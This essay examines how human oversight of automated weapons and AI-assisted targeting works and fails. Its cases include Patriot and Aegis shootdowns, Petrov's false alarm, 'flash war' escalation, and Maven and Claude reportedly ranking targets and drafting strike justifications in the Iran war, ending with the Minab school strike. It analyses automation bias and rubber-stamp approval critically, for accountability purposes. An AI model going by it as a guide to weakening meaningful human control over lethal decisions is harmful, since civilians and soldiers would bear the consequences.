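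One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But they had no direct reading of the amount of cooling water and had to infer it from the level in a tank, which was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline gave human error as the main cause.

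The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand. One pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. It then tilted so far that the computer classed the readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the stall warning came back. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

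Elish does not deny that these operators made mistakes. The pilots had enough information to save the aircraft, though the design made that information hard to use. But she argues that the people who built and ran the systems also contributed, and often had more control. Schieman's account of Green suggests a way to avoid blaming operators alone, because blaming the person closest to the harm need not reduce the blame on anyone else.

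A military hierarchy makes the problem worse because senior people decide how much a junior operator can see and do, and may later investigate the operator's mistake. Filler warns that leaders can use AI as a "moral car wash", claiming they lacked the knowledge or control to prevent a death while operators who had no practical way to intervene take the blame. An operator with one second to veto a strike can easily be blamed for a wrongful killing they had little chance of preventing.

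### What the person needs

It is fair to hold people answerable only for what they could have known about and could have done differently. Putting a person in the loop who lacks either ability does not close the responsibility gap. Amoroso and Tamburrini want the human in control to be an "accountability attractor", so they need that person to have real powers as well as a formal role.

The person needs *knowledge* of how the weapon fails and of the place where it will operate. A certificate that the weapon passed its tests is not enough, because a commander could read it without learning that nobody tested the weapon on wet roads. Sparrow's point about programmers applies here too, since a warning can shift responsibility to the user only if the user receives and can understand it.

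They also need the *authority* to act on what they know. Green's leaders could have taken him off duty. A lieutenant whose orders leave no choice about when or where to launch is much less responsible than the headquarters that issued them.

Formal authority means little unless the person holding it has a real chance to refuse. In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Enemark considers fighter pilots who would supervise several armed drones while flying their own aircraft. Under British policy, delegating tasks to AI must not create a "responsibility gap". Enemark argues that control is meaningful only if the person has time to override the AI before it does harm, and that overwhelmed people may trust the machine because they have no alternative. Pilots must also be able to refuse without ruining their careers.

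A commander who knows the weapon's faults, sets its limits and is free not to launch it need not approve every target to answer fairly for the launch. If nobody can intervene after the launch, she also answers for accepting that, but not for failing to stop a strike she could not see.

Finally, there has to be a record of who decided what. Scharre told Metis that even when a ship fires an ordinary cruise missile, people are responsible but perhaps no single person is. Without a record, each of them can blame another. Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a human to answer for the result. Software can log the data it used in far more detail than a soldier could remember, and investigators can use the log as evidence for or against a commander.

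The contents of the record largely determine whom it can implicate. If it contains only the machine's recommendation and the operator's click, an investigator will find one human decision and one person to blame. It should also show who cancelled or waived a test, who wrote the target criteria, what warnings reached the commander, what the operator could see, and how many seconds the operator had. People should make these entries at the time, and someone outside the chain of command should keep a copy, because the people with the most to hide may otherwise be able to edit the record.

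## Supervising a weapon that fires on its own

Investigators can use such a record only after something has gone wrong. The practical reason for a human role is to prevent mistakes by having someone watch the weapon while it operates and intervene. Militaries have supervised air and missile defence systems this way for decades, so there is some evidence about how well it works.

### What the supervisor can see and stop

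The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort an interceptor already in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for the Army over more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to defend against nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, among ordinary air traffic, where it can much more easily misidentify objects. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode gives operators few ways to influence how the software picks its targets, short of stopping it.

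As MIT Technology Review explained, operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, not the aircraft itself. The system can also send a coded query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), that friendly aircraft answer automatically. An aircraft that does not answer may be an enemy or may have a broken transponder. A supervisor who has only the screen is therefore checking the computer's conclusion against the computer's own data.

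The US Navy's equivalent is Aegis, which tracks many targets at once and has an automatic mode for when missiles approach from several directions. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that militaries have not used such modes widely in combat.

### How many seconds there are

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 km away. The missile arrives in about 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, or in about 28 seconds at 900 metres per second. The supervisor has less time than that, because the interceptor needs time to reach the missile. If the ship must hit the missile at least 5 km away and its interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, it must launch the interceptor at least five seconds before the missile reaches that distance.

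| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until impact | 83 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Shared among eight missiles | 10 seconds each | 3.5 seconds each |
| Time until the last useful launch | 62 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Shared among eight missiles | 8 seconds each | 2 seconds each |

In the time available, the supervisor has to notice the track, diagnose what it is, decide whether to intervene, and act. If noticing takes 3 seconds, diagnosis 15, the decision 5 and the action 2, the total is 25 seconds. A supervisor could manage this for one slow missile, with time left to ask somebody else. With one fast missile, the supervisor runs out of time during diagnosis, and with eight missiles, the supervisor runs out of time whether they are slow or fast. Better displays and buttons would shorten the noticing and the acting, but diagnosis takes most of the time.

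A supervisor could save time by judging all eight tracks together, since missiles that appear at once from the same direction probably have the same origin. But if one of the eight is a friendly aircraft returning home, judging them together would let the weapon shoot it down and kill its crew.

If the operator runs out of time to decide, a semi-automatic system holds its fire and the ship may be hit, while an automatic system fires and may hit the friendly aircraft. Attacks by Yemen's Houthi rebels have at times left American sailors only seconds to decide, according to Fortune (2024).

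### The Patriot in 2003

Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first. On 22 March 2003 a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The descent fitted the software's criteria, which were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The aircraft did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

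The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had no wider picture of the airspace and could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that it chose its own targets.

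The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board thought if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. An American investigation found that the crew had followed the rules and not been negligent, according to the US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

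Commanders then tried to add a human check. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error engineers later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

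Central Command's summary of its own investigation differs from Hawley's account. As reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, a person had to act before the weapon could fire, but did not know that this act would fire it. The two accounts therefore differ on whether anyone meant to fire, which may also explain why Sharkey and Scharre describe the human role in these shoot-downs so differently.

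Patriot did succeed at its main job. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that none caused any damage. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriot's two mistaken engagements were an error rate of only about one in 20,000 sorties, but they were also two of its 11 engagements.

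Firing on weak evidence can still be rational. According to slides on the Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), failing to intercept a real missile could kill thousands of people, while hitting a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If we assume 1,000 deaths in the first case and ten in the second, and *p* is the probability that the missile is real, firing leads to fewer deaths on average whenever 1,000*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), which is true for any *p* above about 1 percent. This calculation fits a ballistic missile heading for a crowded base better than it fits the Tornado case, where the crew thought the missile was aimed at their own radar. It also leaves out the option of waiting a few seconds and looking again.

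After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission in time, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended manual operation, and the Defense Science Board wanted new software, displays and training to give operators more control.

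The Army added checks to the chain of command and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

### Vincennes, and other mistakes by people

Having people make the decision themselves does not always prevent civilian deaths. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the decision to fire when the ship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. Crootof attributes the mislabelling of the airliner to the ship's Aegis system, but the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) traced it to the crew.

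The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats on 3 July 1988 when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian military also used. A crewman saw a military IFF code on his indicator and reported the aircraft as an F-14 fighter. Aegis never linked that code to the airliner. The code may have come from another aircraft on the ground, because the indicator kept querying the same spot until someone changed it by hand.

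Over the last minute or so, a crew member repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The ship's data tapes show that it was climbing past 12,000 feet at a fairly steady speed. His own read-out would have shown the climb, as would that of the officer who passed his reports to the captain. The captain was watching the gunboats on large screens that could not display altitude. Medical experts who examined the crew's behaviour suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an attack reject information that does not fit that expectation.

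Just over seven minutes passed between detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for about four of them and had less than a minute to make the final choice. He had held fire once, at 20 miles, because the ship had detected no fighter radar. An officer stood up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. Nearby, the captain of the USS *Sides* judged the same aircraft harmless from its course, its lack of radar emissions and what earlier flights had done.

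The investigating admiral concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. This is good evidence for letting a machine report altitude, but not for letting it decide whether to fire, because Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter. The head of Central Command thought the false reports of a descent might have been pivotal, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted it.

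A more recent case combines human misjudgement with faulty equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea, taking them for Houthi missiles. One missile hit just after the crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know their friend-or-foe identification system was not working properly. Investigators found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, but they also blamed faults beyond his control.

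People were slow to act even after the mistake became apparent. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that after a radio call of "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had already fired both missiles within about a minute. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists as causes a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", meaning that nobody on board challenged the error firmly enough.

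People mistakenly shoot down friendly aircraft without automated weapons too. Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack in March 2026, and all six crew members survived, according to the Associated Press' *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026). Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, attributes all three shootdowns to one fighter pilot.

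### What Petrov knew

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the best-known example of a person correctly overruling a warning system. One night in September 1983 he was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the early-warning system reported an American nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov's job was to report to his superiors, not to launch anything, but they would have had only minutes to respond.

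As Scharre told 80,000 Hours, Petrov knew the satellite system was new and that new systems often fail. He also thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He called the ground radar stations, which should have been able to detect the missiles coming over the horizon, but they had detected nothing. He reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds of a real attack at about even.

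Scharre argues that an automated system would have followed its programming without judging whether the attack made sense or understanding what was at stake. Designers could have automated some of what Petrov did, such as requiring confirmation from ground radar. The podcast's host also suggested that today's language models have enough information about nuclear strategy to flag an attack with five missiles as odd. Scharre accepts that AI might come to understand what is at stake, but is cautious about relying on it.

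The radar call is probably the most useful part of the story for designing a supervisor's job. Petrov checked the satellites against a different kind of sensor, which was unlikely to share their fault. The Patriot operators in April 2003 also had several reports to compare, but these came from the same type of system, and their agreement only made everyone surer of the same mistake. Petrov's good judgement in 1983 shows what a person can contribute with a few minutes, a telephone and some general knowledge, but not how often other officers would have judged as well as he did.

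### Flash wars

Petrov's superiors could have started a war by responding to a false alarm. Scharre worries that autonomous weapons could do the same without anyone deciding to. He compares this to stock market "flash crashes", sudden price collapses that no trader intended, which have occasionally happened when trading programs reacted to one another within milliseconds. In a "flash war", weapons on both sides would respond to each other and escalate faster than people could control.

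Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with armed robot boats that return fire and signal nearby boats to join in. A faulty sensor makes one boat shoot. If each round of responses takes five seconds, a commander who needs a minute to work out what has happened will be 12 rounds into a battle by then, even though every boat after the first worked as designed. Testing would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because neither navy can test its boats against the other's secret software.

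Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to deal with flash crashes, suspending trading when prices move too sharply. This works because an exchange can halt its market for everybody. Scharre points out that nobody can pause the fighting for both sides in a war. A navy could switch off its own autonomous boats, but it would then have to trust the other side to stop shooting.

The analogy to a market crash exaggerates the speed of most fighting. Boats and missiles need seconds or minutes to cover the distances between them, which gives people some time to intervene, though less as the forces get closer together. Losses in combat are harder to undo, however, because nobody can reverse a sinking the way an exchange can cancel trades made during a crash.

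Scharre's argument also applies to wars that people started on purpose, because leaders must still be able to limit and end them. A commander can tell soldiers that they may defend themselves but must not start a war, and trust them to work out what this means in the situation they face. Scharre is not sure that AI systems would interpret such an order sensibly, and he thinks more autonomy would have made the Cuban Missile Crisis more dangerous. Autonomous weapons could also make a war harder to end. If two governments agree to a ceasefire but some of one side's weapons keep attacking because the order has not reached them, the other side may well see this as bad faith.

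The pressure for speed works against human supervision. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made faster but worse decisions. Scharre fears an arms race in speed, in which each military hands over more to machines because it expects its rivals to, even if none is comfortable doing so. He likes the idea of a speed limit on warfare but does not know how anyone would enforce one.

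He thinks, though, that finding the best way to use a technology has usually mattered more than having it first, and that the fastest force does not always win. A weapon that quickly attacks the wrong ship, or starts a war its government did not want, gives its owner no advantage.

### When a supervisor makes a weapon safer

Whether speed justifies removing the supervisor depends largely on the harm a pause could do. A supervisor who wrongly stops a ship's defences when a missile is 17 seconds away may lose the ship, whereas one who wrongly stops a drone searching for trucks usually misses one truck and may get another chance at it. The case for automatic missile defence therefore does not extend to every weapon that would work faster without people. The risk of escalation widens this difference, because a drone that crosses a border to attack is more likely to start a crisis than a gun that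 shoots down an incoming missile.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. The exemption is sensible, since a defender facing eight fast missiles would have less than five seconds to decide on each. For every other weapon, five seconds is very little time, enough to press a button and perhaps notice an obvious mistake. The Patriot crew who mistakenly shot down the Tornado had about a minute. A minimum would be more useful if the drafters based it on how long trained operators take to diagnose difficult cases.

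Even with more time, that crew would have needed something to check the screen against, such as a link to headquarters. The *Vincennes* had accurate data on board, but the captain's displays did not put it in front of him. Supervisors also need to know which mode the weapon is in, what each command will do, and whether equipment such as the IFF is working.

Staying alert is hard even with good equipment. After the 2003 shoot-downs, an Army general described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance from people who watch a machine that is nearly always right. They also lose practice at the task they are supposed to take over. Hawley wants crews to train on difficult cases until they know from experience when to doubt the system. He says an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew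 is in practice fully automated.

He thinks automatic mode is clearly necessary against a mass attack by ballistic missiles, and operators who trust the system too little can also get people killed by interfering. But he objects to using it when conditions do not call for it, as the Army did in 2003, when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

This suggests giving the supervisor decisions that can be made before an attack. Nobody can reliably judge eight tracks at two seconds each, but an officer with an hour's warning can judge whether a missile attack is likely, whether friendly aircraft are due back, and whether to switch to automatic mode. People can also set up safe corridors for returning aircraft in advance, as the Defense Science Board recommended. Supervision during the attack is then a second safeguard, and a weak one when the missiles are fast. If an enemy jams the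 link to a distant weapon, its users can't supervise it and must rely on the limits they set before launch.

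## Approving targets that software proposes

Decision-support systems require a person to approve each target before a weapon fires. This seems to avoid the main problem with automatic defences, but the person can approve a target with a click, without judging it. Judging a target means learning enough about it that they might reject it. Someone who approves a thousand targets without learning anything that could have changed their mind has not judged any of them, even though they were in the loop for every strike.

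Scharre raised this in Vox's *How the US might be using AI in Iran* in early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. He recalled the criticism that, in Israel's campaign in Gaza, people still approved the targets but had so many to get through that their oversight was perhaps sometimes "more of a rubber stamp". He also said that people trust an answer because an AI produced it, and should be more sceptical.

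### From raw data to an approved target

Much of the work on a target is over before the approving officer sees it. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, works roughly as follows, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) and Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*:

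1. Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted communications in a single interface, together with what intelligence agencies already hold on possible targets.
2. Image-recognition software picks out objects such as vehicles, buildings and people.
3. Software nominates targets. It ranks them, recommends a weapon for each, and assembles the details of the strike into a package.
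4. People review the package.
5. An officer authorises the strike or forwards the package for further approval.

Mistakes can enter at any stage. Maven identifies objects with only about 60 percent accuracy, according to Defense Department figures reported by Military Times. A reviewer who looks at the picture can often catch a tractor that the software has labelled as a tank. An error in the underlying database is harder to catch because the picture shows a real building in the expected place and only the label is wrong. Intelligence officers are therefore supposed to check older entries against newer imagery or data from a second agency, according to a New York Times report republished by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

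Accounts differ on what language models do in this process. According to Military Times, Anthropic's model Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times reports that Claude works with Maven but does not directly create targets. If software does write the justification, the reviewer starts with a finished argument for the strike and has to think of any argument against it without help.

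In late March, Scharre told Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast that in demonstrations of Maven, people still guide the software closely, asking it specific questions and inspecting the answers, according to a summary in Rosa Del Mar's *Autonomy Definition, Continuum, And Incremental Autonomy Creep* (2026). But he worried that this would change as AI systems take on longer tasks and work with one another, until people review targets only in name.

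Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the war, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That promise covers only the fifth stage, and though it may well be true, officers could keep it while approving every package without reading it.

### How long a reviewer has

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. One person reviewing all of them without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Twenty reviewers who split the targets and each worked a 12-hour shift would have had about 14 minutes per target.

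The figure of 20 is illustrative but plausible. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that before the war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with 20 people, performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Most of those 2,000 were presumably not checking targets, but a military that cuts a staff by 99 percent still loses many of the people who might have noticed a mistake.

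Fourteen minutes is probably enough to compare a target with a recent satellite picture and search for the name of the building, but it is not enough to resolve a contradiction between two sources by tracking down the analyst who wrote one of them. If two people have to check every target independently, each has seven minutes per target. Giving every target an hour of one person's time would take 84 reviewers. These are averages, and a sensible team would spend two minutes on a radar in the desert and much longer on a building in a town.

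The calculation also assumes that all the reviewing took place on the day of the attack. American officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Some targets may therefore have had hours of careful study. But a review done years before a strike describes the place as it was then, so for a prepared target, the date of the last review matters more than the time spent on it.

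The pace fell after the first day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The same 20 reviewers would have had 42 minutes for each target, though by then they had probably used up many of the prepared targets and had to do more of the work from scratch.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known claim about hasty approval concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers reportedly knew that the software was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

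The Israeli army denied this, describing the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people its forces could attack. It said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the original story. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they say the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike is probably wrong, and they think the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in an identification Israeli commanders required. People still repeat the figures as fact. Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026) quotes a technology journalist who gave both without qualification when the war with Iran began.

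The two sides may partly describe different things, since an army can require an independent examination that tired officers do not carry out. Without logs of the reviews, outsiders cannot tell how common 20-second approvals were.

If the reported numbers are right, the check was close to useless. Among 1,000 people marked by the software, 100 would not belong to an armed group, and confirming that the target is a man would save only the women among those 100. The explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer is not entirely reassuring either, because somebody has to choose how confident the software must be before it marks a person, and a lower threshold produces more names and more mistakes. A commander who sets that threshold may consider it carefully, but this is one decision affecting thousands of people, not a judgement about each of them. Whoever reviews the individual targets has to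 make that judgement.

### Experiments on people who check software

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which the pictures were partly hidden and the time limit was seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, after the cadets gave a first answer, a supposed teammate suggested one that was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could keep their answer or switch. The researchers described this teammate as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested.

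The cadets were compared with 702 members of the public in nine countries, aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough to work out the right answer, the public switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for the cadets. These are percentages of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those when the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated from a statistical model that the rate was about 18 percent for the public and 8 percent for the cadets.

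The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible, as long as the cadets get an honest account of the testing.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. This figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include rounds in which a participant had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Given the design, the cadets should have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, and the researchers count 516. Still, people do sometimes disregard accurate data, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

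The 2022 data come from a larger study of 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore make reviewers' judgement worse before improving it, although the study compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone.

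Participants in other experiments have deferred to AI much more. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), lay participants identified enemies and civilians in ambiguous images and decided whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Stanford Daily, cites a Wharton experiment in which people followed wrong AI answers about three quarters of the time and did worse with a 30-second limit.

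The difference is probably due in part to how much the participants could check. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare the picture with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had little to go on except an uncertain impression. If so, a reviewer who has only the software's package is in the worse position, like Holbrook's participants.

Lay participants are an imperfect substitute for officers. In the practice rounds, the public identified 52 percent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets identified 77 percent. The groups still differed in how often they followed advice after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and experience with AI, so lay studies may well overstate how often trained people follow bad advice on a familiar task.

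But real reviewing is harder in other ways. The cadets were volunteers in their early twenties, with no queue of targets and no general waiting for an answer. They also committed to an answer before hearing the advice, while someone reviewing a package sees the software's answer first. The experiment measured only whether people followed bad advice, and could not measure whether they would miss a problem because the software gave no warning.

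Better software can make people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors from checking too little when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose software gets 100 of 1,000 targets wrong and alert reviewers catch half of the errors, so 50 get through. An improved version gets only 20 wrong, but its reviewers have grown complacent and catch two, so 18 get through. The new version is safer, but its reviewers prevent two mistakes instead of 50. That is acceptable if they are there only to reduce errors, but not if they are there because a person ought to consider each life before ending it.

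### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports at least 157 deaths, 120 of them pupils, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

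The Minab school's site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By 2016 a wall separated it from the base, and later satellite pictures show a playground and sports markings. The school had its own website. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, a New Indian Express article that draws on Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry, reports that an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a military facility.

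Press accounts disagree about why nobody caught the error in time. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited former military officials who said people were at fault. Semafor argued that an AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake and that a simple internet search could have prevented it. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, said the databases contained warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

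Bloomberg's account in September emphasised the software more. As relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials involved in the inquiry said that some personnel at Central Command, which ran the war, had relied too heavily on AI and had expected Maven in particular to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also mentioned cuts to civilian-protection staff, and an order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise the targets.

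According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. The company added that nothing showed its software had caused the error.

These accounts can mostly be true together. People failed to update the database, some reviewers assumed that software would notice, and commanders who had been warned went ahead. None of the accounts shows that an AI chose the school by itself. Palantir's reply is also compatible with the officials' version, because software can work as designed while its users wrongly believe it checks certain things. But a company that supplies such a system should make sure its users know what the system does not check.

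Lack of time is only part of the explanation. Even at 14 minutes per target, a reviewer could have opened a recent satellite picture and seen the playground, but it seems that nobody was required to do so before the strike. If the school had been on a list since it was part of the base, a reviewer may also have assumed that somebody had already checked it.

Most of this comes from unnamed officials because the Pentagon has not released its report. The officer who led the inquiry submitted findings in April to Central Command, which kept them. By early July the command had not ordered the intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that review. In October Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary,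 had told staff the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike on the town of Lamerd. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that the United States denies this.

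### Signs of empty approval

Nobody can see from outside whether a reviewer was thinking. An inspector can, however, look for three patterns in the records.

Review times may be nearly the same for every target. A hotel that might house soldiers should take longer to assess than an air-defence radar, so if a reviewer spent 40 seconds on each, both reviews were probably superficial.

Reviewers may also reject almost nothing, which is more suspicious the more often the software is wrong. If one nomination in ten is wrong and the errors are unrelated, the chance that 50 in a row are all correct is about 0.5 percent, so a reviewer who has approved 50 in a row has almost certainly approved a bad one. If only one in a thousand is wrong, a careful reviewer would usually approve 50 in a row too. Earlier reviewers may already have removed the bad targets, so an inspector should count rejections at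 every stage.

The third pattern is that the reviewer consulted nothing outside the package. This is probably the most telling of the three, because a reviewer who has only the software's evidence can check whether the conclusion follows from it but not whether the evidence is true.

Reviewers who know that their review time and rejection rate are being measured can manipulate both by waiting before they click and rejecting a few targets at random. Good results would be harder to fake in an exercise that included targets the organisers knew to be wrong, such as a clinic that the database lists as a barracks. The share of these targets that reviewers catch is a direct measure of their checking.

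All of this requires records, which militaries don't always have. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that the Pentagon could not determine whether it had used AI in certain strikes in 2024. Poor records also make it easier to blame the reviewer unfairly.

### What makes people check

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs for reducing automation bias get people to engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations from the software are a less dependable remedy. If they are simplistic or hard to follow, they can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Attaching a paragraph of fluent reasoning to each target could therefore make human approval less meaningful.

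Independent verification seems most likely to work, provided that the second source is independent of the first. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong. If checking them against new satellite images exposes 80 percent of these errors, four remain. If the second source is a database that copied the same outdated entries, all 20 remain and the reviewer is more confident in them than before. Petrov's call to the radar stations was an independent check, and looking at recent imagery of Minab would have been one too.

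Software could also look for reasons to reject a target. After the strike on the school, Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence for factors that would disqualify a target, according to Bloomberg's source. A warning centre could similarly use a second program to assemble the best case that an alarm is false, using arguments like Petrov's. Reviewers would then not have to think of every objection themselves. The value of such programs in real operations is unproven. If a program finds no objections, reviewers may treat that as clearance, which is close to the mistake that officials described at Central Command. A program also cannot detect evidence, such as a playground, in images it has not been given.

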